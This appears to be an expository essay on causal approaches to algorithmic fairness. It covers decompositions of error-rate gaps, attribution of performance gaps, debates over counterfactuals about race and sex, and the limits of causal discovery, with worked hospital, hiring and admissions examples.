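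A path-specific criterion could resolve the conflict. If someone judges the path group → delay → stay acceptable, delay becomes a resolving variable and the hospital may predict X + D. Whether the path is acceptable depends on how the prediction is used. A hospital that plans beds and home care needs to know who will stay longer, and patients with long delays suffer if it underestimates their stay. An insurer that used the same prediction to set premiums would charge people more for living far from a hospital. Counterfactual fairness forbids both uses, while a path-specific criterion can allow the hospital's and forbid the insurer's.

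A drawback of this permission is that the hospital may have caused the delays itself, for example by closing a clinic near group 1. An accurate prediction would then include the effects of that decision like any other fact about the patients.

### Counterfactual error rates

Another approach is to apply causal analysis to the errors. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) split a gap in error rates into direct, indirect and spurious parts, as they had already done for a gap in outcomes.

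They begin with an extreme example from criminal justice, in which a defendant's race, prior convictions and some other demographic trait always coincide. One classifier predicts reoffending from race, another from prior convictions and a third from the demographic trait. All three make identical predictions, so their false positive rates differ between racial groups by the same amount. Equalized odds therefore can't distinguish them, even though race influences the prediction directly in the first, through prior convictions in the second, and has no causal effect in the third.

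The definitions look like the ones for predictions, except that they consider only people with the same true outcome *y*. Let ŷ be the wrong prediction for these people. The rest of the notation is the same as for predictions, but W now stands for all the model's inputs other than group membership, and the outcome stays at *y* throughout. The three parts are

$$ER^{d} = P(\hat Y_{1,W_0}=\hat y\mid A=0,Y=y)-P(\hat Y_0=\hat y\mid A=0,Y=y),$$

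$$ER^{i} = P(\hat Y_{1,W_0}=\hat y\mid A=0,Y=y)-P(\hat Y_1=\hat y\mid A=0,Y=y),$$

$$ER^{s} = P(\hat Y_1=\hat y\mid A=0,Y=y)-P(\hat Y_1=\hat y\mid A=1,Y=y).$$

The theorem states that, for any classifier and any causal model,

$$P(\hat Y=\hat y\mid A=1,Y=y)-P(\hat Y=\hat y\mid A=0,Y=y)=ER^{d}-ER^{i}-ER^{s}.$$

We prove this by substituting the definitions. The two middle terms cancel, leaving only the actual error rates of the two groups.

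The definitions assume that we can fix the outcome at *y* while changing the person's group. For example, we take a defendant who would not reoffend and imagine that the same person belonged to another race and still would not reoffend.

### A worked example from hiring

Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate the direct part with a made-up hiring table of six women and six men. It gives each person's education and hobby, the classifier's decision and whether the person should have been hired. It also gives the counterfactual decisions, which nobody could observe in reality. Five of the women should have been hired.

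| Applicant | Actual decision | As a woman, with the education and hobby she would have had as a man | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| 2 | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| 3 | Rejected | Hired | Hired |
| 4 | Hired | Hired | Rejected |
| 5 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Wrongly rejected | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Four of the men should have been hired, and the classifier rejected one of them. The false negative rate is therefore 40% for women and 25% for men, a gap of 15 percentage points.

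The table contains enough information to split the whole gap, using a version of the theorem that follows the women instead of the men. That version is also in Zhang and Bareinboim's technical report.

- **Direct**: if these women had the education and hobbies they would have had as men, the classifier would reject 20% of them when it treated them as women and 40% when it treated them as men. Being treated as a woman lowers the error rate by 20 points.
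- **Indirect**: their actual education and hobbies raise the error rate from 20% back to 40%, which is 20 points.
- **Spurious**: if they were men in every respect, the classifier would still reject 40% of them, compared with 25% of the actual men. This adds 15 points.

The sum is −20 + 20 + 15 = 15. The direct and indirect effects cancel, which the error rates alone would not reveal.

Makhlouf and colleagues calculate only the direct part, as 4/5 − 3/5, and conclude that the direct error rate is higher for women. But 4/5 and 3/5 are the shares of qualified women whom the classifier would *correctly* hire, so in this example the direct effect helps women.

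A spurious part can arise even when, as in the survey's causal graph, gender shares no cause with any other variable. The invented numbers for nine people also need not follow the graph closely.

### Where a missing cause ends up

For example, the hospital flags everyone with the marker X, which group membership doesn't affect. Because nobody recorded U, it misses 50% of the deaths in group 1 and 25% in group 0.

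Changing a patient's group would change neither the marker nor the decision, so the direct and indirect parts are both zero. The theorem then implies that the entire 25-point gap is spurious. The gap in false positive rates is also entirely spurious.

The reason is that each error rate covers only patients with the same outcome. Group and marker are unrelated among all patients, but among those who died, 75% of group 0 had the marker and only 50% of group 1 did. Both the marker and group membership affect who dies, and selecting people by a common effect of two variables generally makes the variables correlated, which is called "explaining away". If a patient died without the marker, something else must account for the death, and in group 1 that is more often U. Zhang and Bareinboim mention this effect in a footnote, but describe the spurious part as the result of characteristics that group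 membership doesn't affect, such as a defendant's age. Here the marker is such a characteristic, but its distribution is the same in both groups, and the gap comes from U.

The same is true if group membership causes U. Suppose that living far from the hospital delays group 1 patients, and nobody records the delay. The path group → delay → death is causal, but the indirect part counts only paths from the group to the *prediction*. An unrecorded delay can't influence the prediction, so it would be a mistake to read "spurious" as "not due to group membership".

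The gap can also appear in another part if the hospital uses the information differently. Suppose it knows each group's risks and raises its threshold to 70%, so that it flags the marker's carriers in group 0 and nobody in group 1. It then misses 25% of the deaths in group 0 and all of them in group 1. Treating the group 0 patients as members of group 1 would raise their false negative rate from 25% to 100%, so the whole gap of 75 points is direct, even though the same variable is missing as before.

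If a disease causes different symptoms in the two groups and the model uses the symptoms, the gap is indirect, because changing a person's group changes the symptoms even when the disease stays the same. The three parts therefore describe how the model produces its errors, but not whether a missing variable causes the gap or whether recording one would close it.

### Should each part be small?

Zhang and Bareinboim propose training classifiers under limits on the three parts. An anonymous reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, objected that it was unclear why each part should be small. Another asked why it makes sense to compare only people with the same outcome.

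The hospital example supports the first objection. Suppose the hospital ignores group membership and flags a share *q* of patients with the marker and a share *r* of the others. Among the patients who died, it flags 0.75*q* + 0.25*r* in group 0 and 0.5*q* + 0.5*r* in group 1. These are equal only if *q* = *r*, so the hospital must ignore the marker. Using group membership doesn't help if the hospital must bring all three parts to zero for both false negatives and false positives, because only a lottery does that. The limit would remove the model's only useful information, even though the problem is that nobody recorded U.

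Limits are easier to justify when the causal paths themselves are objectionable. If a classifier treats members of one race more harshly than otherwise identical members of another, limiting the direct part of the gap addresses that treatment, while limiting the overall gap may not.

### Estimating the parts

If an analyst knows the full structural causal model, the three parts follow from the same steps of abduction, action and prediction as counterfactual fairness. Usually the analyst has only a causal graph and observational data. Zhang and Bareinboim give formulas for some of these cases. For the direct part,

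$$ER^{d}=\sum_{w,c}\big[f(1,w,c)-f(0,w,c)\big]\,P(w\mid A=0,c,y)\,P(c\mid A=0,y),$$

where *f* is the classifier's probability of making the wrong prediction, *w* covers the inputs that group membership or the outcome affects, and *c* is a set of other variables, including any other inputs. Everything in the formula is available. The analyst can run the classifier with the group switched and count the rest in the data.

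The formula is valid only if the set *c* accounts for every non-causal connection between the inputs in *w* and the group or the outcome. Zhang and Bareinboim call a classifier "counterfactually explainable" if such a set exists. In their graph for COMPAS, race affects prior convictions, which affect reoffending. A classifier that uses prior convictions fails the condition because no other variable can account for the direct arrow from prior convictions to reoffending.

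This is a serious restriction for risk models because any input that group membership affects and that itself affects the outcome, such as a patient's delay before admission, will cause the same failure. Such inputs are often the most useful predictors and the most likely to raise questions of fairness. Analysts can still use the formulas when the inputs are variables that group membership doesn't affect, or symptoms of the outcome, provided they also record any shared causes.

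### What the experiments found

Zhang and Bareinboim tested the method on artificial data from a known causal model, so they could calculate the parts exactly. They trained one classifier without constraints, a second so that its gap in false positive rates was half as large, and a third so that each of the three parts was half as large.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Direct part |
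|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90.4% | −47.6 points | 38.1 points |
| Half the gap | 90.4% | −23.8 points | 62.0 points |
| Half of each part | 90.1% | −23.8 points | 19.1 points |

The gap is negative because group 1 had the lower false positive rate. The direct effect had the opposite sign, so the second classifier reduced the gap by treating the groups more differently. An auditor who looked only at error rates would have seen a smaller gap and no loss of accuracy. The third classifier achieved the same gap with half the original direct effect, but lost 0.3 points of accuracy.

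The technical report adds a simulation on counterfactual fairness, in which the researchers limited the overall causal effect of group membership on a classifier's predictions to 6 points. Group membership still had a direct effect of −10.2 points and an indirect effect of 9.6 points on the classifier's true positive rates, and the two nearly cancelled.

The test on real data was less conclusive. Classifiers trained on the COMPAS records predicted reoffending from race, age, gender and prior convictions. Without a constraint, accuracy was 74.6% and the gap in false positive rates was 7.7 points. Limiting the gap to 1 point reduced it to 0.5 points and lowered accuracy to 73.7%. But both classifiers used prior convictions, which made the direct effect impossible to estimate.

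The researchers therefore dropped prior convictions and trained the classifiers again. The direct effect was now 6.6 points without a constraint and 1.5 points with a limit on the overall gap. They call both significant, though 1.5 points is barely above the 1 point they allowed. Limiting the direct effect reduced it to 0.1 points, with an accuracy of 72.1%. Part of the lost accuracy may come from dropping prior convictions, which was necessary to measure the effect. One reviewer also questioned whether it was reasonable to assume that this data had no unmeasured confounders.

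### Attributing a gap to particular variables

Some newer methods are designed to identify which variables account for a difference in accuracy. Most compare a model's performance in two settings, such as two hospitals, but an analyst could compare two groups of people in the same way.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, split the difference in error between two populations into stages. They first give the first population the second population's mix of covariates, keep the relation between covariates and outcome fixed, and record how much the error changes. They then switch to the second population's relation between covariates and outcome and record the remaining change. Because they divide the covariates into basic ones, such as demographics, and all others, there are three terms in total. In the hospital with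 the marker X, both covariate terms are zero because the two groups have the same share of carriers, so the outcome term accounts for the whole 15-point gap in zero-one loss.

Feng and colleagues then divide the covariate and outcome terms, except the term for basic covariates, among individual variables. They measure how well a change in one variable, or in a few, reproduces the pattern of gains and losses in accuracy across different kinds of people. Each variable's share is its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every order in which the variables could be added. The method doesn't require a causal graph, and it gives confidence intervals.

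They tried it on two models.

| | Hospital readmission | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | All patients and heart failure patients | Nebraska and Louisiana |
| Accuracy | 70% and 53% | 84% and 66% |
| Main source of the drop | Different covariates | Different relation between covariates and outcome |
| Variables with the most credit | Drug-related conditions; mental and substance use disorders in remission | Annual income |

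The hospital's clinicians found the readmission result plausible, since over 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. A simple comparison of averages would have helped little, because nearly every variable differed significantly between the two populations.

For insurance, Feng and colleagues suggest that income may matter differently in Louisiana because the cost of living is different. If so, the cost of living is the missing variable, and the difference was attributed to income because income was in the data. They list several reasons why a variable might score highly on the outcome term, including omitted predictive variables, measurement errors, different definitions of the outcome, and a real difference in the variable's effect. An analyst can use the method to decide where to look for a missing variable, but not to identify it.

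The same research group later judged that approach too demanding because it needs unrealistically large datasets (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025, *Who experiences large model decay and why?*). In their replacement, SHIFT, an expert chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss of accuracy that matter. Hypothesis tests then check whether any subgroup at least that large has lost more accuracy than the chosen amount. This could reveal problems that averages hide. For example, a model might be 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another, but much less accurate for some of the second hospital's patients.

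If SHIFT finds such a subgroup, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the loss. Singh and colleagues report that the method found the relevant changes in simulations and that corrections based on it improved real models. However, SHIFT lists a variable as a possible explanation when the test fails to reject it. With a small dataset, the test rejects few explanations, so an expert may have to choose among many variables.

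*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such attributions vary. The study examined models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using 53 patients, four imaging centers and seven annotators. It measured performance by the overlap between the model's outline and an annotator's. When the annotator changed, the method attributed a loss of 7.4% to differences in annotation and 1.6% to differences in scanning. When the imaging center changed, it attributed 6.5% to scanning and 2.6% to annotation.

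The order is as expected, but the spread around each figure was larger than the figure itself (7.4 ± 8.9, for example). The method also assigned some loss to whichever factor the experiment was not meant to change. Gordaliza and colleagues think that real differences between the datasets may explain this, and they recommend checking the method on artificial data with a known answer. They also warn that focusing on the dominant cause could hide rare failures that affect minority patients.

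Even with unlimited data, a method can attribute a difference in outcomes to the wrong variable. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) examines techniques that estimate how much of a difference in average outcomes comes from the covariates and how much comes from the way they relate to the outcome. Economists have long done this with linear models. Newer versions use flexible models and split the model's formula into one piece per variable. The paper shows that these versions misattribute the difference whenever the split depends on how the covariates are distributed.

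For example, suppose that the outcome is the product of two independent covariates, X₁X₂, in both populations, and X₂ averages 1 in one population and 3 in the other. One common way of splitting the formula gives X₁ a separate effect equal to its distance from its average, multiplied by the average of X₂. The effect of X₁ appears three times as large in the second population, although the formula is the same. In an analysis of an error gap, this mistake could lead someone to investigate the wrong variable.

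*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes a change in the population from a change in how software produces the model's inputs. It notes that data-monitoring tools usually raise alerts about data quality without showing whether a problem affects the model. If a hospital's software started to record delays differently for one clinic, a model could become less accurate for that clinic's patients even though the patients had not changed. *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions, not in its errors, so it doesn't by itself account for an error gap.

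An auditor may also compare the wrong groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used an algorithm to find subgroups of medical images that a model had checked for an enlarged heart. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these subgroups, and the differences were larger than those between subgroups defined by recorded information. Accuracy differed significantly in 8 of 17 subgroups. The share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% to 61%, which may explain some of the differences but could not explain all of them. In one subgroup the model was strongly biased toward finding an enlarged heart, and its accuracy differed by 26 points from its accuracy on the other patients. Finding such a subgroup shows that its images differ from the rest in some way, but someone still has to look at them to work out how.

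## What it means to imagine a person in another group

An analyst who splits an error gap into causal parts, or checks whether a prediction is counterfactually fair, has to work out what else would have been different had a person belonged to another group. This makes sense only if "had this patient been of another race" has a definite meaning. In the red car example, the meaning comes from an equation, which implies that a group 1 driver with a redness of 1.5 would have had a redness of 0.5 in group 0. Critics doubt that any fact about an actual driver corresponds to the 0.5.

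### Causes that nobody can manipulate

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that a cause has to be something that could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment. When we say that a drug cured a patient, we compare the patient's outcome with the drug to the same patient's outcome without it. We can observe only one of these outcomes, but the patient could have either taken the drug or not. Holland thought that attributes such as sex can't be causes in this sense, because someone whose sex was different would no longer be the same person. On this view, "she did well on the exam because her teacher coached her" is a causal claim, while "she did well because she is a woman" means only that women did better on average.

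Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race comes before almost everything else about a person, including schooling, income and manner of speech. Researchers who hold those things constant to isolate the effect of race therefore remove some of the effect they want to measure. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup and gets a $50,000 bank loan without collateral or identification. The makeup changes how the banker treats Murphy, but it can't show what he would have been like if he had grown up white.

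Researchers who use causal graphs generally reject Holland's restriction. They allow an analyst to set a variable to any value in the equations, even if no one could do so in reality. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* calls the slogan "no causation without manipulation" a dogma that led to a prohibition on calling sex or race causes. Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour took the same side in their 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*. The economist James Heckman objected that Holland had confused defining an effect with estimating it, since an effect can be well defined even if no data would reveal its size.

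Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, note that sex at birth is random enough for a whole population to resemble a large randomized trial. They find the comparison with a trial much less reasonable for race, which children inherit along with their parents' wealth and neighborhood.

Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which might be possible, though nobody could carry out all of them together. For a loan applicant, these might include a different childhood neighborhood and different treatment by employers. This is a good answer to Holland, but the modeler has to decide which interventions to include. Suppose the different neighborhood would have raised the applicant's credit score by 30 points, and the different treatment by another 20. Her score "had she been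 white" would then be 20, 30 or 50 points higher, depending on what the modeler includes.

### What race and sex consist of

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the argument about manipulation misses the real problem. Most academics and judges say they accept a constructivist theory of race, which holds that racial categories don't follow from biology but were created by people over centuries through slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation. These practices gave physical features such as skin color their social meaning. If that is right, segregated housing is part of what race is in the United States, and an analyst can't change race while holding its parts fixed.

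In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) direct this objection at causal graphs. They distinguish causes from constituents, which make a thing what it is. An oxygen atom and two hydrogen atoms make up a water molecule, but they don't cause it the way a thrown rock causes a window to break. A chemist also can't find out how water behaves with one fewer hydrogen atom, because what remains is a hydroxide ion, not water.

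Their main analogy is religion. Sunday Mass and belief in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is. A causal graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" would imply that every Catholic could attend Saturday services at a synagogue instead while Catholicism otherwise stayed the same. This follows from modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one equation in a causal model and leave the others unchanged. Counterfactual fairness depends on modularity because the analyst changes the person's group and keeps every other equation.

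Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is like Catholicism in this respect. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but discrimination law doesn't exist to prevent it, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. The law does exist to prevent the rejection of women, because sex already affects which subjects people study and which careers others expect them to choose. In a graph, these social facts appear as effects of sex, but they are what makes the rejection discriminatory.

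The earlobe argument shows that the social facts matter, but not that they are part of what sex is. Smoking, for example, matters because it causes cancer, but cancer is not part of smoking. A defender of causal graphs could therefore agree about why sex discrimination is wrong and still treat career expectations as an effect of sex.

The objection has also reached people who work on machine learning. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, applies the objection to a well-known statement by Judea Pearl. Pearl wrote that an employment discrimination case depends on whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same. The post argues that this treats race as skin type alone.

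### A woman applies to a mathematics department

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test their view on Berkeley's admissions, using mathematics as their example of a department that people associate with men. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a university has two departments and equal numbers of male and female applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to mathematics | 50% | 10% |
| Apply to history | 50% | 90% |
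| Admission rate in mathematics | 50% | 40% |
| Admission rate in history | 20% | 20% |
| Overall admission rate | 35% | 22% |

If women applied to the two departments as men do, the usual calculation would put their admission rate at 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%. Department choice would then account for 8 points of the 13-point gap, and the mathematics department's lower admission rate for women would account for the other 5. But the calculation assumes that the department would still admit women at a lower rate if they made up half its applicants. If it is harsher toward women because few of them apply, the difference might disappear, and women's overall rate would be 35%. The 30% figure describes a world where women apply to mathematics as often as men but everyone still thinks of it as a subject for men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann see no reason why we should be able to learn from such a world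 whether the actual department discriminates.

This problem is much smaller when only one applicant changes. If one woman had applied to history instead of mathematics, both departments would have stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves accept that individuals can depart from their category, as a Catholic who rejects the pope does. Counterfactual fairness concerns one person at a time, so its defenders can ignore worlds in which mathematics has become a different kind of subject, but they still need to know what this woman would have been like as a man.

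Most causal models in the fairness literature assume that the background factors are independent of each other and that nothing in the model causes group membership. Fawkes and colleagues show that these assumptions often lead to an implausible conclusion, that if the women who applied had been born male, they would on average look exactly like the men who applied.

Suppose men and women do equally well on a mathematics test, but discouragement keeps all but the best women from applying. The male applicants average 70 points and the female applicants 85. A model fitted to the applicants would attribute the 15-point difference to sex, and imply that the average female applicant would have scored 70 as a man. But sex has no effect on scores, so she would still have scored 85. A predictor that is counterfactually fair according to this model would treat her like an average male applicant, even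 though she is better at mathematics.

Fawkes and colleagues make the same point about a student whose disability halves the time available for study. A student who reaches law school despite this is probably exceptional, but the model would treat her as an average applicant without the disability. To correct the model, the analyst would need information about people who never applied, and admissions records leave them out.

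### Changing only what the decision-maker perceives

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed asking a narrower question, which is how a decision-maker such as an employer or police officer would act if they perceived a person's race differently. The experiment changes the decision-maker's perception rather than the person's race, and it starts when the decision-maker learns that race. Everything that happened to the person earlier stays the same, which removes Holland's objection and the problem with timing.

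Experiments with job applications vary the group an applicant seems to belong to. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, describe the best-known one, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly put Black-sounding or white-sounding names on résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, and a better résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more. Because the names were assigned randomly, differences in the applicants' qualifications can't explain the result. The US Supreme Court described a similar test in a 2020 employment decision about sex discrimination, which changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes.

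Kohler-Hausmann accepts that these experiments can provide evidence of discrimination but denies that they isolate race. An employer may read a high school diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé than on a white applicant's, because segregation produced schools of different quality. A researcher could list a mostly white school or an integrated one on both résumés, but employers might read those differently too. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the experiment is convincing because most people already believe that applicants with these credentials deserve the same response.

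That objection is more about what to call the result than whether to trust it. Weinberger, in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, treats the name as a signal that matters to an employer because it carries information about race. The 50% difference is then an effect of the signal, and employers' beliefs about schools may be one reason for it. But what the result is called has practical consequences. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, so such studies could establish or discredit claims in court.

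An experiment of this kind is a weak test of a risk model. The insurer that uses only the redness of the car would pass it, because its formula ignores the name on the application. Yet according to the causal model, a driver's prediction would have been 0.8 lower if the driver had belonged to the other group. Any model that uses neither group membership nor names would also pass, however much its training data reflect past discrimination.

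The records may depend on what somebody perceived. In a case against a sheriff's office in North Carolina, a government expert analyzed 20,059 traffic stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected what happened after a stop. The judge objected that the expert hadn't controlled for factors such as the driver's demeanor toward the police. But an officer who has already seen that a driver is Latino may behave differently, provoke a different response and write a different report. Controlling for what the report says could then hide the discrimination, and a risk model trained on such reports would learn from the effects of that discrimination.

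Researchers could study part of this process directly by giving doctors identical case descriptions with different patient names and comparing the notes they write and the tests they order. If doctors ordered fewer tests for one group, that would be one reason why a predictive variable is missing from that group's records. The experiment would not detect a variable that is missing because patients live far from the hospital and arrive late.

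### Race as a summary of other variables

Mossé and colleagues offer the most detailed recent reply to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. They accept that race has constituents but deny that race and its constituents must appear in the same causal graph. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. One model could explain its behavior by the exact shade, such as crimson or scarlet, and another by the broad color. Both models are correct, even though an object cannot change from red to blue without also changing its shade.

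An alignment connects the two models by specifying which shades count as red. The broad model is a proper abstraction of the detailed one if changing the shade and then finding the corresponding color gives the same result as changing the color directly. Similarly, race can be a variable in a broad model while names, neighborhoods and social norms are variables in a detailed one. Changing race then means changing whichever detailed variables the alignment assigns to it.

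This allows race to be a cause, but it requires the modeler to specify what the change includes, which Kusner and colleagues' shorthand leaves open. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that different alignments can lead to different verdicts about discrimination, and that choosing one takes normative judgment. At Berkeley, for instance, an alignment might count department choice as a constituent of gender. A gap that arises through department choice would then be an effect of gender itself, and nobody could excuse it by calling department a resolving variable.

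The abstraction may also fail. For the bird, every change from a red shade to a blue one has the same effect on pecking. In a credit model, changing an applicant's neighborhood and changing her employment history could move the score by very different amounts. A single variable called race would then summarize these features poorly, and "the effect of race on the score" would have no single value.

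### What survives the objection

Much of the analysis of error gaps doesn't require imagining a person in another group. Noise, bias and variance depend on predictions and outcomes for actual people. Recording U closed the gap in the hospital example because the hospital learned something new about its patients. The tests by Pfohl and colleagues also use actual people, reweighting them to show whether a difference in covariates accounts for a gap.

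An auditor can still switch the group that a classifier receives as input and run it again, as in Zhang and Bareinboim's formula for the direct part of a gap in error rates. This experiment shows how the classifier uses that input. The indirect and spurious parts are more open to objection because they require the covariates that a person would have had in the other group.

Berkeley's admission rates by department are also unaffected and remain evidence against the claim that committees favored men. But if department choice is part of gender, the analyst can no longer interpret the split between direct and indirect effects as separating gender from something else. The legal categories that Plečko and Bareinboim matched to those effects also become harder to separate. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the usual distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact fails because it treats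 practices that help constitute race as if they were neutral. Path-specific effects don't avoid the difficulty. As an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes, they cover more of the routes by which race affects an outcome, but the analyst still switches race between white and black at the top of the graph.

Kohler-Hausmann's argument weakens counterfactual fairness the most, but the method's simplest rule still works. That rule, from Kusner and colleagues, lets a predictor use only variables that group membership doesn't affect. If neighborhood is part of race rather than an effect of it, a predictor that uses neighborhood uses race, so the modeler should leave neighborhood out whichever view is right. The disagreement matters more for a variable like a law school applicant's LSAT score. Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 model subtracts the part of the score that race and sex predict and uses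 the remainder. If Kohler-Hausmann is right, we have no reason to think this remainder measures what the applicant would have been like without the influence of race.

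## Why observational data rarely settle the causes

Kohler-Hausmann doubts that there is any fact about what a person would have been like in another group. Even if there is one, it may be impossible to learn from data, however many people the dataset includes.

### Two models that no data can separate

Suppose group membership A and an unrecorded background factor U are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hospital uses a covariate X, such as whether a blood test is positive, directly as its prediction. In one model, X equals U for everyone. In the other, X equals U in group 0 and 1 − U in group 1.

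| | X is always U | X is the opposite of U in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group 0 with X = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Share of group 1 with X = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Share with X = 1 if a researcher put everyone in group 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Effect on a person's X of changing their group | none, for everyone | X flips, for everyone |
| Is the prediction X counterfactually fair? | for everyone | for no one |

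Each combination of group and X would appear in the hospital's records with the same frequency under both models. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would give the same results under both. If the outcome depends only on X, the error rates are also the same, so measuring accuracy doesn't distinguish the models either.

As in Silva's variant of the red car example, the difficulty is that nobody observes the same person in both groups. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) describes the general situation. If researchers have recorded every common cause, they can work out how an outcome would be distributed under each condition, but they can only set bounds on how one person's outcomes under the two conditions are related.

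Suppose that 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 have a marker, and that the groups are otherwise comparable. At least 20% of people would gain or lose the marker if their group changed, since the rates differ by that much. But the figure could be as high as 80%, if nobody would have the marker whichever group they were in.

Recording another covariate can narrow the range. Suppose the marker's rates in the two groups are 10% and 20% among younger people and 50% and 80% among older people, and that half of each group is younger and half older. Then 10% to 30% of younger people and 30% to 70% of older people would change, or 20% to 50% overall. If we also assume that belonging to group 1 never removes the marker, the answer is exactly 20%, but no data can test that assumption. At their strongest level of assumption, Kusner and colleagues settle such questions by stipulating exact equations.

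### Two roles of an unmeasured variable

Neither coin model omits a common cause, but real datasets usually do, which adds a further problem. An unmeasured variable can lower accuracy, confound a causal analysis, or both.

| What the missing variable U does | Graph |
|---|---|
| Lowers accuracy but does not confound | X → Y ← U |
| Confounds but does not lower accuracy | X₁ ← U → X₂, and X₁ → Y ← X₂ |
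| Does both | X ← U → Y, and X → Y |

Suppose a rare gene variant affects whether patients die but is unrelated to whether they are treated. If the hospital doesn't record the variant, its predictions of death are less accurate, but comparing treated and untreated patients still gives the correct effect of the treatment.

For an example of confounding alone, let X₁ be college grades, X₂ the LSAT score, Y first-year grades in law school and U the amount of private tutoring a student had. If tutoring affects first-year grades only through college grades and the LSAT score, a law school that knows both can't predict first-year grades more accurately by also asking about tutoring. But tutoring makes college grades and LSAT scores correlated, so an analyst might conclude that good college grades raise LSAT scores.

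To put numbers on this, suppose that belonging to group 1 lowers both scores by one point and that college grades have no effect on the LSAT. Tutoring adds the same amount, U, to both, and each score also has a random error of its own. All three have a variance of 1. A regression of the LSAT on college grades and group then gives

$$\text{LSAT} = 0.5 \times \text{grades} - 0.5 \times A.$$

The analyst would conclude that half of the one-point LSAT gap arises through college grades, when none of it does. If the law school accepted differences that arise through college grades, it would excuse half the gap by mistake.

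Severity of illness, which affects both blood tests and deaths, does both.

The hospital can detect a loss of accuracy by recording a candidate variable for a small sample and checking whether predictions improve. That check can't rule out confounding, because a variable that doesn't improve predictions may still be one that a causal analysis needs.

### What causal discovery algorithms return

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a graph from data. Many do this by checking which variables are correlated, and which correlations disappear when another variable is held fixed. Suppose that distance from the hospital and death are correlated, but not among patients with the same delay before admission. Three graphs would produce this pattern:

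- distance → delay → death
- death → delay → distance
- distance ← delay → death

The data can't distinguish the three graphs, so an algorithm returns them all as an equivalence class, the set of graphs that fit equally well. Background knowledge helps choose among them. Death comes last, and a delay doesn't change where a patient lives, so only the first graph is plausible.

Two common algorithms, PC and GES, assume that no unobserved variable is a common cause of two recorded ones. FCI allows for such variables and marks the ends of arrows that the data leave undetermined. All three algorithms also rely on a version of faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects don't cancel out exactly. The coin model in which X flips violates this assumption. Group membership changes X for everyone, but it raises X for half of them and lowers it for the other half, so group and X are uncorrelated.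 An algorithm would find no arrow from group to X, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that its prediction was fair.

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran all three algorithms on the same census data about income. PC's graph had a direct arrow from sex to income, along with several indirect paths through marital status, type of employer and hours worked. GES's graph had a direct arrow from sex to income and no path from race. In FCI's graph, the only fully directed path ran from marital status to income, which left the roles of race, sex and age unresolved.

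Zanna and colleagues stress that finding no path from race with one method doesn't show that race has no effect. The census data don't include discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education, so no algorithm could have included them. Zanna and colleagues did not establish that the three graphs are equally plausible, and an economist might rule some of them out. But an auditor who had run only GES could have reported that race had no effect.

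Researchers have proposed several ways to handle uncertainty about the causal graph. For example, *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) compared the graphs that several algorithms produced from heart failure data with one based on experts' knowledge. The comparison measures how well the algorithms agree with the experts, who may also be wrong.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) proposes running a discovery algorithm on many resampled versions of the data and reporting how much the fairness results vary across the graphs. This is a sensible check for small samples, but it can't reveal an assumption that fails in every run. In the coin example, the algorithm would find no arrow from group to X in nearly every resample, so the auditor would report little uncertainty whichever model was true.

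Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, start from a causal graph in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. They give a criterion for when such a graph determines a counterfactual quantity, and bounds on that quantity when it doesn't. Their method avoids listing every fully directed graph consistent with the original.

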